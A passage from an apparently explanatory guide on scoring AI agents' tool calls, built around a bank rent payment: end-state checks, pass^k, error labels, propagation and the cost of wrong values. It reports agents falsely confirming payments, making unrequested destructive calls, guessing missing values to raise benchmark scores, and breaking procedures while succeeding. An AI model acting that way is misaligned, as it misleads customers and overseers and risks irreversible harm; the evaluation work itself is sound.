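| Pays account 40718832 | The payee | Fail |
| Sends "03/01/2027", gets an error, then sends "2027-03-01" | None | Pass |
| Sends "03/01/2027", gets an error, and tells the customer the payment is set up | No payment exists | Fail |
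| Pays 40718832, cancels that payment, then pays 40718823 | None, if the bank deletes canceled payments | Pass |

In both rows with a badly formatted date, exact match would fail the first call. The end-state check passes the agent that recovered and fails the one that gave the customer a false confirmation, because it doesn't rely on what the agent said. It also handles ambiguous dates without a special rule, because the record shows the day the bank's software will pay. This works only if the simulated bank interprets dates as the real one does.

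The reworded memo still fails, because a database comparison is as literal as exact match. The designer can exclude the memo from the comparison and send it to a judge, as in the argument-by-argument scorer. The designer also needs to exclude fields such as the reference number and creation time that a real database gives each payment, because they would differ between two runs of identical calls. When Kovalenko and Redchych took snapshots of the leaderboard's services for their own analysis, they left out the random-number generators and a clock reading.

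The result in the last row depends on how the bank designed its database, even though the agent does the same thing either way. If the database keeps canceled payments and marks them "canceled", the final records contain one more payment than the reference, and the agent fails.

A scorer that accepts any sequence of calls will sometimes accept a bad one, and some benchmarks also require particular calls. *EgoBench*'s main score requires the correct final database and every reference call. It would fail an agent that skipped a required identity check, but also one that found Dana Ruiz's account through a different lookup.

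### Repeated attempts and pass^k

An agent that passes once may fail the same task the next time. τ-bench introduced a measure for this, **pass^k**, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. Pass^1 is the ordinary pass rate. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, then for four attempts

pass^4 = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66 percent. A customer who asks for the same rent payment in four successive months would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistake.

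Testers estimate pass^4 from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four attempts contain only successes, so the estimate for that task is 15/70, or 21 percent. The benchmark's figure is the average over all its tasks.

A benchmark's pass^4 can't be worked out from its pass rate alone, because tasks differ in difficulty. An average of 90 percent could mean the agent has a 90 percent chance of solving each task, which gives a pass^4 of 66 percent. It could also mean the agent always solves 90 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, which gives a pass^4 of 90 percent.

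Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) report figures between these extremes in *τ-Knowledge*. They tested agents on 97 banking tasks that require finding the bank's rules, and some of the agent's tools, in about 700 documents. The best pass^1 was 25.52 percent and the best pass^4 was 13.40 percent. If every task had been equally hard, a pass rate of 25.52 percent would have given a pass^4 of only 0.4 percent. The agents must therefore have solved some tasks dependably and others almost never. A developer can look for what the unsolved tasks have in common.

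Like the ordinary pass rate, pass^k treats every failure alike.

### Versions and scores in late 2026

The banking tasks became part of τ³-bench, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026. In the same release, Sierra added tests of voice agents and made many corrections to the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), software alone grades all but one of the 97 banking tasks.

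In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, replaced τ²-bench's telecom tasks with the τ³-bench banking tasks to separate the leading models better. In August, it moved to version 1.0.1, which fixed errors in how the grader scored runs that went wrong and then recovered. The canceled payment above is a run of this kind, and such runs are evidently hard to score even for specialists.

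In September, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking tasks with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private tass from the software company Zapier. An agent works across simulated business applications such as email, spreadsheets and customer records. Artificial Analysis's methodology describes two kinds of assertions about the final state. An objective is something the agent has to make true, and a guardrail is something that is true at the start and has to stay true. The score for a task is the share of objectives the agent completed, or zero if it broke any guardrail.

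For the rent payment, the objective would be a payment to Dana Ruiz with the right details, and a guardrail would require that no other account receive money. The agent that paid both Dana Ruiz and a stranger would now score zero, and the wording of the memo needn't affect the score. Whoever writes the test still has to think of every guardrail in advance.

GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 percent with partial credit on these tasks in September, but in the same runs it met every objective without breaking a guardrail on only 41.6 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 did so on 32.1 percent.

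τ²-bench remains in use for narrower purposes. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* runs the airline tasks continuously to compare the companies that host each model, and GPT-5.1 led with 80.0 percent on 20 November 2026. OpenRouter chose the benchmark to detect differences between hosts, so its table is a poor guide to which model is most capable.

### Harm that the final records don't show

A correction can restore a database without undoing the harm. Suppose an agent emails a customer's bank statement to a stranger and then deletes the message from the "Sent" folder. If the simulated mail service stores only the sender's folders, the final records match those of an agent that never sent the email, even though the stranger still has the statement.

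Timing causes a similar problem with payments. The agent that scheduled a payment to account 40718832 for March and then canceled it did no harm, because the bank still had the money. If the customer had asked for an instant transfer, the recipient could have withdrawn the $1,250 before the agent noticed the mistake. A simulated bank that lets the agent reverse any payment ends up with the same records in both cases.

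Kovalenko and Redchych measured how often the Berkeley leaderboard overlooks calls that nobody asked for. They ran each of its 128 functions in the simulated services, compared the state before and after, and found that 49 functions change it. Two people and two language models then judged 24 of these to be destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. A new scorer replayed each model's logged calls and failed any conversation with a destructive call beyond those in the reference, or with a repeated call that changed the records twice.

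Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model, had the highest official score on the 200 basic conversations, at 77.0 percent. Its score fell to 62.5 percent under the new rule, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5 to 69.0 percent and took the lead. The small model made 48 unrequested destructive calls, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Some of those calls were probably harmless. If the reference moves a file and the model copies it and deletes the original, the result is the same, but the rule counts the deletion as unrequested. End-state checks are attractive because they let a model reach the result in different ways, and penalizing extra calls removes some of that freedom. For a bank, the penalty seems worthwhile when the extra call moves money but not when it only reads a balance.

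The leaderboard also gives models a reason to guess. In two of its four multi-turn categories, one turn lacks a function or value that the model needs, so the model should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that the checker skips this turn because the reference contains no call to compare. In one example, the user wants to buy shares but doesn't name the company. A model that guesses the company places an order that nobody could undo in a real market. The order affects the model's score only if it changes the records that the checker compares in later turns.

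Liu and Han then added one line to GPT-5.4's instructions, telling it not to ask questions. In the category with missing values, the model tried to change something on 22.8 percent of incomplete turns, up from 11.4 percent, and its official score rose from 31.5 to 45.0 percent. A bank that chose its assistant by this score would favor one that fills in an amount when a customer says only "Pay Dana Ruiz". τ-bench has less of this problem because its simulated customer can answer questions.

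An agent can also reach the right records by luck. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) lists τ-bench among the benchmarks that don't explicitly require an agent to gather evidence before acting. An agent that guessed Dana Ruiz's account number correctly would pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a right outcome reached by breaking the rules a "corrupt success". The paper found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of τ-bench successes, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026).

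Those percentages don't measure harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, got full marks on τ²-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them. But one very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade but a customer might never notice. Skipping an identity check before a payment would count the same.

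Other effects fall outside the simulation. If the payment goes to the wrong account, Dana Ruiz may charge the customer a late fee, but the bank's database has no field for the fee. An overpayment of $11,250 could make the customer's next mortgage payment bounce, but a test that stops after one conversation ends before that payment is due.

### From a changed record to its cost

Comparing records one by one shows what an error changed, such as the payee in one run and the memo in another. Exact match on the arguments would show this too, but comparing records can also show effects that no single argument reveals, such as a payment the agent made twice.

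The comparison doesn't measure how serious each difference is. Counting changed fields has the same weakness as partial credit for correct arguments, since the wrong payee and the reworded memo each change one field. A scorer that looked only at the customer's balance would give no penalty for paying the wrong person, because the balance falls by $1,250 whether the money goes to Dana Ruiz or to a stranger.

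## Recording which argument failed and how

A pass or fail for each request is enough to rank models, but a developer can't use it to work out what the failures would cost or how to prevent them. The scorer should therefore write down each faulty argument as it finds it. Six fields cover most needs: the argument's name, the expected value, the actual value, the kind of error, its first cause, and whether the call ran. For faulty versions of the rent payment, the records could look like this:

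| Argument | Expected | Actual | Kind of error | First cause | Call ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `date` | "2027-03-01" | "03/01/2027" | Formatting slip | This call | No |
| `memo` | "March rent" | None | Missing argument | This call | Yes |
| `amount` | 1250 | 12500 | Wrong value | This call | Yes |
| `payee_account` | "40718823" | "40718832" | Wrong value | This call | Yes |
| `payee_account` | "40718823" | "51190467" | Wrong value | Choice of payee | Yes |

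In both of the last two rows, the model sends $1,250 to the wrong person. In one, it found the right account number but miscopied it, which the bank could prevent by having its software fill in the number. In the other, it chose the wrong saved payee and copied that person's number correctly, so the bank would do better to ask the customer to confirm the name.

A call with a bad date and a bad account number gets two records, because a scorer that stops at the first failure, as the Berkeley leaderboard's does, may record only the less serious failure.

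The last column is needed because ordinary software logs mostly capture calls that break. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* that such logs may miss a wrong value of the right type. They found that a simple classifier using an open model's internal activations could often detect these errors.

Recording which earlier result the model took a value from also helps. In an example from *From State to Action* (2026), a search returns two attractions, each with three identifiers. The user picks the museum, and the next tool needs its identifier in Wikidata, a public database. Two fine-tuned models choose the right tool and museum but copy the wrong identifier from the museum's row. A bank's list of payees could cause the same confusion if it held a customer number beside each account number.

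### A fixed order of checks

One fault can fail several checks at once. A call to the wrong function, for example, usually lacks some of the right function's arguments too. A scorer that runs its checks in a fixed order can give each failure one label, taken from the first check it fails. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, use this order:

1. Did the model make a call?
2. Does the call have a valid structure?
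3. Does the function name refer to a known tool?
4. Is it the right tool?
5. Are all the required arguments present?
6. Do the argument values match the expected ones?
7. Did the call run and lead to the right result?

A payment without an amount fails at step 5, and the wrong amount and the wrong account both fail at step 6. ToolRobustBench labels every mismatch at step 6 "incorrect argument". The bank's scorer should run step 6 on each argument separately and use its rules for each type to tell formatting slips from wrong values. It should also catch the missing memo at step 6, because the memo is optional and step 5 doesn't fail a call without it.

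The order of the checks affects the counts. *ToolWeaver* (2026) also labels only the first error, and it checks the choice of tool before the arguments. In its hardest group of tasks, 95 percent of failures were wrong tools and only 4.9 percent were wrong arguments. *ToolWeaver* calls the low figure artificial, because the model rarely chose the right tool and so few calls reached the argument check. A developer who wants the rate of argument errors should divide the number of those errors by the number of calls that reached that check.

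The first check that fails doesn't always identify the cause. Zheng and colleagues introduce a known disturbance into each test, such as a renamed tool, a confusing request, a corrupted result or a simulated timeout. Their software has a list of the failures that each disturbance can cause, directly or as a knock-on effect. If an error looks like a knock-on effect, the software traces it back to an earlier stage. The record keeps both the "observed error" and the "primary error". Four more fields give the earliest stage that failed, the stage the error came from, whether the two error labels differ, and whether the source is one the disturbance shouldn't have affected.

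Human annotators agreed with the software's primary label on 81 percent of 86 comparable records. Zheng and colleagues also tested, on 98 failures, whether correcting the output of the stage identified as the source of the failure would make the task succeed. It did in all 48 cases with a single fault, which is almost true by definition, and in 23 of 28 cases with knock-on effects. It did in none of the 22 cases with several independent faults, which is a good reason to record each fault as well as label the call.

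Knowing the stage where an error began can also prevent a useless repair. Confusing requests often led models to choose the wrong tool and therefore give the wrong arguments. Telling GPT-5.4 mini to take more care over arguments did not improve its success on these tasks, which stayed at 21 out of 30. On tasks with renamed tools, listing the familiar names beside the new ones raised its success from 21 to 30 out of 30.

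These tests cover single calls to simulated tools, and the tracing depends on knowing which disturbance the tester introduced. A bank scoring real conversations doesn't have that information, so its scorer has to trace a value back through earlier results to find the first cause.

### What the labels show

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 items from the Berkeley leaderboard ten times on each of three models. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 301 times. Wrong arguments accounted for 263 of these failures and malformed output for 2. Most of the other 36 had the wrong number of calls. Malformed output accounted for 30 percent of failures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and 7 percent for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. When the stronger models failed, they mostly produced calls that software could read but that didn't match the answer key.

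The label "wrong arguments" covers missing arguments, wrong types and any value outside the answer key, so the 263 cases probably include some formatting slips and perhaps some correct values that the key didn't list. Many of the failures are also repeats. With the models set to vary their answers as little as possible, Gemini failed 28 items in every run and gave mixed results on 4, so all 301 failures came from 32 items. It is therefore useful for developers to count the items that fail as well as the total failures.

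Chen and colleagues then made small changes to the wording around each request, such as adding a line that told the model to use the tools when needed. Gemini's accuracy stayed between 80 and 82 percent, but some different items failed. The paper reports that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning the same prompt. This ratio is misleading, because it compares differences on single items with differences between the average scores of whole runs, and averages vary much less. The paper's appendix has item-by-item figures for reruns, which allow a fairer comparison:

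| Model | Standard deviation after rewording (median) | Standard deviation between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 points | 11 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 points | 10 to 11 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 3 to 5 points |

Rewording therefore mattered for two of the models, but far less than you would expect from the headline ratio. Saving the exact prompt with each failure is still useful, because a small change in wording can decide whether an item fails.

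A study from Apple divides argument errors more finely. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, had one model write test scenarios, including the expected tool calls, from the descriptions of seven sets of tools. A stronger model then scored the calls. Each record with an argument error got one label, for the aspect with the lowest score:

| Aspect of the argument | Records |
|---|---|
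| Value | 223 |
| Relevance | 44 |
| Format | 35 |
| Type | 31 |
| Completeness | 16 |
| Name | 11 |

These are faults in tests that a model wrote, so they don't measure how often agents make each error. The judge also had to score the value as zero if the argument's name was wrong or a required argument was missing, so the count of value errors may include other kinds of error. Still, a second judge from another company also found value errors to be the most common by a wide margin.

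The worst results came from tools for Git, a system that stores versions of software. Seven of these tools have an argument called `ref`, which means the commit to start from in one and the version to compare against in another. A scorer that groups errors by argument name alone would combine errors from these different uses, so each record should also include the tool's name.

Some sets of labels identify errors other than wrong values. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests models on unfamiliar tools, GPT-5 left out a required parameter 8.7 times per task at one level of difficulty. It was also the only model with frequent format errors. But the benchmark takes its labels from the server's messages about failed calls, so it can miss a wrong value that the server accepts.

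Benchmarks were already using fine-grained error labels in 2024. ToolScan separated wrong values, wrong names and wrong types, according to the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested phone assistants in conversations where users gave details bit by bit or changed their minds. The model had to write out its call after every turn, and the benchmark reported separate rates for wrong argument names, missing arguments and wrong values. It also reported a progress rate, the share of turns the model completed correctly before its first error. A model that first fails on the fourth of five turns has a progress rate of 3/5.

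On the last turn of these conversations, GPT-4o had wrong names in 6.6 percent of cases, missing arguments in 8.8 percent and wrong values in 8.4 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 15.2, 22.1 and 4.2 percent. The small model's errors were again mostly structural. More recent work has divided wrong values further. Xu and colleagues, for example, count wrong times separately.

### Errors by the role of a word

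A scorer can also sort errors by what the affected word does in the request. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) ran 594 spoken requests through three automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems and had a small language model turn each transcript into a tool call. In a separate test, they took correct transcripts of 210 of the requests and changed one word at a time. In "Set the temperature to 22", changing "the" to "a" leaves the call unchanged, but changing "22" to "32" sets the wrong temperature.

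| Role of the affected word | Failed calls after real recognition errors | Loss of accuracy after changing one word |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "not" | 20 of 42 (48%) | 25.7 points |
| Number | 35 of 104 (34%) | 21.9 points |
| Name of a person, place or thing | 37 of 128 (29%) | 17.1 points |
| Cue to the intended action | 23 of 87 (26%) | 12.4 points |
| Other argument value | 29 of 159 (18%) | 9.5 points |
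| Function word, such as "the" | 19 of 201 (9%) | 2.9 points |
| Other words | 17 of 236 (7%) | 1.4 points |

The counts for real errors pool all three recognizers. A transcript with several errors appears in several rows, so misheard numbers didn't necessarily cause all 35 failures in their row. The one-word test avoids this problem and puts the roles in the same order, which makes the pattern more convincing. However, the requests were all in English, the speech was synthetic, and the two language models were small ones from 2024. The percentages may be quite different for current assistants.

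If the bank accepts spoken requests, its scorer should take the expected value from what the customer said, as Wang and colleagues do, not from the transcript. When the speech recognizer transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and the model copies "fifty" into the call, the record should list the recognizer's error as the first cause.

### When one error spoils later calls

Many requests need several calls, and the later ones reuse what the earlier ones returned. Suppose the customer also asks for a receipt to be emailed to Dana Ruiz. The assistant picks "D. Ruiz" from the saved payees, but that is a different person. It pays that account, looks up the account's email address and sends the receipt there. Under exact match, all three calls are wrong, although the assistant made only one mistake. This spread of an error to later calls is called **propagation**.

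*Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) distinguishes propagation from drift, in which an agent starts with the right record and later switches to a wrong one. Agents drifted in 18 percent of the office tasks they had begun correctly. Forcing an agent to keep its first choice eliminated drift. But when the researchers gave agents a wrong record at the start, the same rule raised the number of wrong actions from 907 to 2,746. A developer therefore needs to know where an error began before choosing a remedy.

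Exact match can hide how well an agent works after its first mistake. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on chains of up to eight calls. Each tool turned one number into another by a formula the model couldn't see. The model had to pass the result to the next tool, which it chose by whether the number was odd or even.

Under exact match, none of the 869 calls that followed an error counted as correct. Once a model has a wrong number, the reference for its next call contains a number that only the correct chain of calls would have returned, and the model has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it by accident. A model that followed the odd-or-even rule perfectly from then on would therefore get the same score as one that chose tools at random.

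The remedy is to credit a later call if it correctly continues from the value the agent holds. Under this rule, the agent is correct to look up the email address for the account that received the money and to send the receipt there. Only the choice of payee counts as a new mistake. Noorain and colleagues applied the rule to saved outputs, so they didn't need to call the models again to rescore them.

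For calls made before any error, both rules gave the same accuracy, 65.8 percent, as they should. After an error, accuracy fell by 100 percent under exact match. Under the new rule, it fell by about 15 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 32 percent for ALLaM 2 7B, relative to each model's accuracy before an error. These two estimates are rough, with ranges of 2 to 27 percent and 7 to 50 percent, but most of the later failures under exact match still seem to have been carried over from the first mistake.

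The new rule takes more work because the scorer has to calculate the right next call for whatever value the agent holds. It also makes scores harder to compare between systems. A high score no longer means that the task succeeded, since an agent could pay the wrong person and then handle every later step correctly. Noorain and colleagues report both scores for this reason, which seems right for a bank too.

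The result may be less extreme for real requests. It comes mainly from two small models, and the arguments were whole numbers that the models only had to copy. In the bank example, Dana Ruiz's account number is still in the list of saved payees, so an assistant that notices its mistake can look it up again. Exact match can detect this recovery.

An agent shouldn't get credit for continuing if it could have noticed the problem. Diao and colleagues use four labels that depend on what the agent could see when it acted:

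- **New error:** the agent makes a mistake that the information in front of it should have prevented.
- **Inherited consequence:** the agent continues from an earlier mistake that it can't yet see.
- **Missed correction:** the agent can see the mistake and could fix it, but doesn't.
- **Successful correction:** the agent fixes the mistake, and the results confirm it.

The misdirected receipt is an inherited consequence if the bank's confirmation shows only an account number, but a missed correction if the confirmation shows the name "Daniel Ruiz" and the assistant sends the receipt anyway. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, has a useful test for inherited errors, which is whether the step would probably be right if someone corrected the earlier result. An earlier mistake isn't enough to make an error inherited, because the agent may also have made a new one.

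An error carried over from an earlier step can still do new harm. A receipt sent to the wrong person reveals the customer's payment to a stranger, whichever step caused the error. The scorer can count one mistake when it measures the model's skill, but it should record every wrong payment and message so that the harm can be assessed later.

None of these labels shows how much an error matters. If the correct amount is 1250, entering 1251 and entering 12500 produce records with the same argument, kind of error and first cause, and both calls run. The customer overpays by $1 in the first case and by $11,250 in the second.

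## Working out what a wrong value costs

A scorer needs to estimate the damage from each error it records to distinguish a $1 overpayment from one of $11,250. Most of that estimate comes from answering four questions: whether anything rejects the call before it runs, how much is at stake, whether anyone can undo the effect, and who else the error harms.

A formatting error usually rates well on all four counts, because the software rejects the call before anything happens. A wrong payment destination usually rates badly. The call passes every format check, the whole payment goes to someone who may not return it, and the intended recipient gets nothing.

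### A formula for expected cost

The four answers fit into one formula:

expected cost of an error = chance it passes the checks × (amount lost × share not recovered + handling cost + harm to others)

- The **chance it passes the checks** is the probability, from 0 to 1, that neither software nor a person stops the call before it takes effect.
- The **amount lost** is the value of the money or goods that went to the wrong place, at the time the call ran.
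- The **share not recovered** is the fraction of that amount that never comes back, averaged over many errors of the same kind.
- The **handling cost** is what people spend on finding and repairing the error, including staff time, postage and late fees.
- The **harm to others** is an estimate, in money, of what the error does to people other than the customer and the bank.

The formula gives zero for an error that the software always rejects, but each rejection still makes the customer wait a few seconds longer and the bank pay for another reply from the model. A flat $1 for each rejected and retried call more than covers this, so the full cost is the formula's result plus $1 × (1 − chance it passes the checks).

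To price the four faulty versions of the rent payment, we have to assume some things about the bank and the people involved:

- The bank's software checks the date format, and the model corrects the date on its second attempt.
- The bank sets no limit on payments, and nobody notices a wrong amount or account before the money leaves.
- Half of the money that goes to strangers comes back.
- Dana Ruiz, who knows the customer, returns an overpayment in 98 cases out of 100.
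- Handling cost and harm to others are zero, which keeps the comparison to the money itself.

| Faulty argument | Chance it passes | Amount lost | Share not recovered | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `date`: "03/01/2027" | 0 | None | None | $1 |
| `memo`: "Rent for March" | 1 | $0 | None | $0 |
| `amount`: 12500 | 1 | $11,250 | 0.02 | $225 |
| `payee_account`: "40718832" | 1 | $1,250 | 0.5 | $625 |

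On these assumptions, one payment to the wrong person costs as much as 625 rejected dates.

The $625 depends on a guess that half the money comes back. If strangers returned 90 percent, the figure would be $125, and if they returned nothing, it would be $1,250. But all of these are more than 100 times the cost of the rejected date, so the ranking of the two errors by cost is much more certain than the dollar amounts. The $625 also leaves out other expenses. Two hours of staff time at $40 an hour and a $50 late fee would raise it to $755.

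The ranking of the wrong amount and the wrong payee is less certain. The overpayment misdirects nine times as much money, but Dana Ruiz could count the extra $11,250 as the next nine months' rent. If she and payees like her failed to return more than 5.6 percent of such overpayments, the wrong amount would become the more expensive error. An overpayment of $1 costs 2 cents by the same calculation.

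### What can stop a wrong account number

The chance that an error passes is the term a bank can change most easily. Many account numbers contain check digits, which software can recalculate from the other digits to detect typing errors. The IBAN, the international account number that European banks use, has two check digits after its country code. To test an IBAN, software moves the country code and check digits to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on) and checks that dividing the result by 97 leaves a remainder of 1.

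The bank in the example could add two check digits to its own numbers in the same way. Dana Ruiz's account, 40718823, would get the digits 94, because 4071882394 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If the model swaps the 2 and the 3, it writes 4071883294, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the software rejects the call.

This check catches every swap of two different neighboring digits and every single wrong digit. A swap changes the number by a multiple of 9 from 9 to 81, and a wrong digit changes it by 1 to 9, in both cases possibly followed by zeros. None of these differences is divisible by 97, so the remainder always changes. If a model garbles the whole number, the result still passes by luck about once in 97 times.

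A checksum can't detect a valid account number that belongs to the wrong person. In one of the records above, the model chose the wrong saved payee and correctly copied that person's number, 51190467. With its check digits, the number would be 5119046767, which leaves a remainder of 1 and so passes the check. Check digits would therefore cut the cost of the miscopied number from $625 to $1 but leave the cost of the wrongly chosen payee at $625, although both errors send the same sum to the wrong person.

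A name check can catch some of the errors that a checksum misses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the payer's bank to compare the payee's name with the account number before the payer authorizes a transfer in euros. The rule has applied to banks in the euro area since 9 October 2025 and will apply to those in the rest of the EU from 9 July 2027. The European Central Bank lists four possible results: "match", "close match", "no match" and "other". After a close match, the bank shows the payer the account holder's name. If the name doesn't match, the bank warns the payer that the money may go to someone else. The payer can still authorize the transfer in either case.

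The check helps with a model's errors only if the name comes from the customer. `send_payment` has no argument for a name, so the developers would have to add one. If the model chose the wrong saved payee and filled in the name from it, the name and number would still belong together, and the check would report a match. The application should also show the result to the customer, because a model that can authorize payments might proceed despite a warning. For services that don't ask the payer for both a name and a number, the regulation requires the bank to let the payer confirm the payee before authorizing the payment. This seems to cover an assistant that accepts "Pay Dana Ruiz".

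Suppose a name check led customers to stop 80 of every 100 payments to the wrong person. The expected cost of the error would fall from $625 to 0.2 × $625 + 0.8 × $1, or about $126.

The same regulation lets customers set a maximum for instant transfers, per payment or per day, and forbids the bank from executing a payment above it. A limit of €5,000 would stop a payment of €12,500, but not a payment of €1,250 to the wrong person.

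American law on wire transfers relies more heavily on the number. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that the states adopt, covers payment orders whose name and number belong to different people. Under New York's version, the recipient's bank may pay by the number as long as it doesn't know about the conflict, and it has no duty to look for one (New York State Senate, *Misdescription of Beneficiary*). LexisNexis (2019) explains that the rule is meant to promote automation and protects even a bank that negligently missed the discrepancy. Other law governs many everyday consumer payments, so the section may not apply to a particular rent payment.

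The section also says that a bank cannot accept an order whose number refers to no account. A wrong digit therefore does little harm if the resulting number matches no account, but a lot if it matches another person's. A scorer can look up the wrong number in the test bank's records to see which happened.

### Who bears the loss

Once the money has gone, the law determines who can reclaim it and from whom. In the EU, a bank that carried out the name check correctly isn't liable if the customer supplied the wrong account number. If the money went astray because the bank didn't do the check, the bank has to refund the customer without delay.

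Under the New York text, a customer whose order gave conflicting names and numbers doesn't have to pay for the transfer if they prove that the recipient had no right to the money. They lose this protection if their bank proves it had warned them that the payment might be made using only the number. A signed record of the warning is enough proof. Whoever bears the loss can recover the money from the recipient, as far as the law on mistakes and restitution allows.

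The right to reclaim money doesn't guarantee its return. The recipient may have spent it, and a lawsuit over $1,250 could easily cost more than it brings in. None of these rules gives a recovery rate, so a bank should replace the assumed half with a figure from its own records if it has one.

A refund also shifts a loss to someone else rather than removing it. If the bank refunds the customer's $1,250 and recovers half of it from the stranger, the bank loses the remaining $625 instead of the customer losing it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that US courts cannot impose damages on software, so responsibility has to fall on a user, a developer, a platform or some other legal party. A scorer should count the $625 whoever pays it. A bank that counted only its own losses would count a wrong payee as costing nothing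 whenever the customer bore the loss, and might then choose an assistant that often makes this error.

### Can anyone undo it?

Three papers sort agents' actions by reversibility, meaning how far someone can undo the effect of a call and what undoing it takes. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, rates the reversibility of twelve kinds of action that a financial agent can take. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses four classes: idempotent (here, actions that change nothing outside the agent), reversible, compensable and irreversible. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable.

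| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Hsu and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a balance | R0, no effect | Not applicable | Idempotent |
| Edit an internal record | R1, restorable, if the old version is saved | Reversible | Reversible |
| Make a booking or trade that can still be canceled | R2, compensable, if the cost is known and limited | Partially reversible | Compensable |
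| Email an outsider | R4, irreversible | Hard to reverse | Compensable |
| Make a payment that settles | R3 or R4 | Irreversible | Irreversible |

Some entries apply a paper's definitions to an action the paper doesn't name. For example, a settled payment is R3 (hard to recover) under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions if a person or an outside process could get the money back, and R4 if nobody could.

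The papers agree about reading a balance and nearly agree about settled payments. They disagree about email because they ask different questions. Zhai and colleagues ask whether a follow-up can produce a result the user accepts, and a correction does that if the first message gave the wrong time for a meeting. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone outside has seen the information, and no correction helps if the message contained a bank statement. Each answer is reasonable for its own case, so a scorer has to classify each `send_email` call by its recipient and contents instead of assigning one class to every call.

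The class of a payment depends on its arguments too. The customer can cancel a payment scheduled for 1 March but not an instant transfer, which reaches the recipient within seconds under the EU rules. The bank could give customers time to cancel by holding payments to new payees for a day. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't make an action easier to undo, and that developers have to change the tools instead.

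Undoing an action can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit another paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work. Merging the two sets of changes kept the later work but couldn't handle edits to the same line. If an agent's mistake has been in a shared record for a week, the handling cost should include sorting out what people have added since.

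Reversibility classes help in choosing the share not recovered, but they are rough. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the 536 tools in the paper's registry, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the recorded class, and 67 were higher. The comparison isn't an independent test, because an AI system proposed most of these ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. A bank would have to settle those assumptions for its own tools.

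Hsu and colleagues rate payments "irreversible" because the agent can't recall them, but the recipient may still send the money back. The example can therefore treat the payment as irreversible and still assume that half the money returns. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action someone can compensate for may do serious harm first. So a reversibility class can't stand in for the size of the loss or for a severity level.

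### When the harm isn't the face value

The dollar amount in a tool call can be a poor guide to the cost of a wrong destination. Suppose a customer orders a $30 prescription for their mother, and the pharmacy's assistant sends it to Flat 11/2 instead of Flat 1/12, a difference that the Berkeley leaderboard's string comparison would miss. If half of such parcels come back, the expected loss on the goods is $15. A second delivery costs $12. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the delay leads to $5,000 of emergency treatment, the harm to the mother adds an expected $50. The total is then $77, most of it from the rare outcome. This leaves out the mother's loss of privacy if a neighbor opens the parcel and learns something about her health.

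A misdirected email loses no money. The damage consists of the work of handling the error and the harm to others, so a scorer that counted only lost money would give the error no penalty.

People often send information to the wrong recipient. According to Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025), misdirected emails made up 21 percent of the data security incidents that organizations reported to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, from October to December 2024, more than any other type. Beyond Encryption, a company that sells email security, counts 539 reports of data emailed to the wrong recipient in the first quarter of that year. *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics*, from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, also lists wrong recipients as the most common type of breach in early 2026, and loss of confidentiality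 as the most common potential harm.

The counts show that regulators treat an email to the wrong person as an incident even when no money is transferred. They come from reports about human error, so they don't measure how often models choose a wrong address. They also don't measure the average harm from a misdirected email, and most such emails probably do little harm.

Treating a misdirected message as a data breach creates handling costs. Someone has to find out what the message contained, contact the recipient and decide whom to tell. Even if this takes only a few hours of staff time, a misdirected bank statement costs far more than a rejected call. Beyond Encryption notes that UK organizations have 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, and that late reports can lead to penalties of up to £8.7 million or 2 percent of global turnover.

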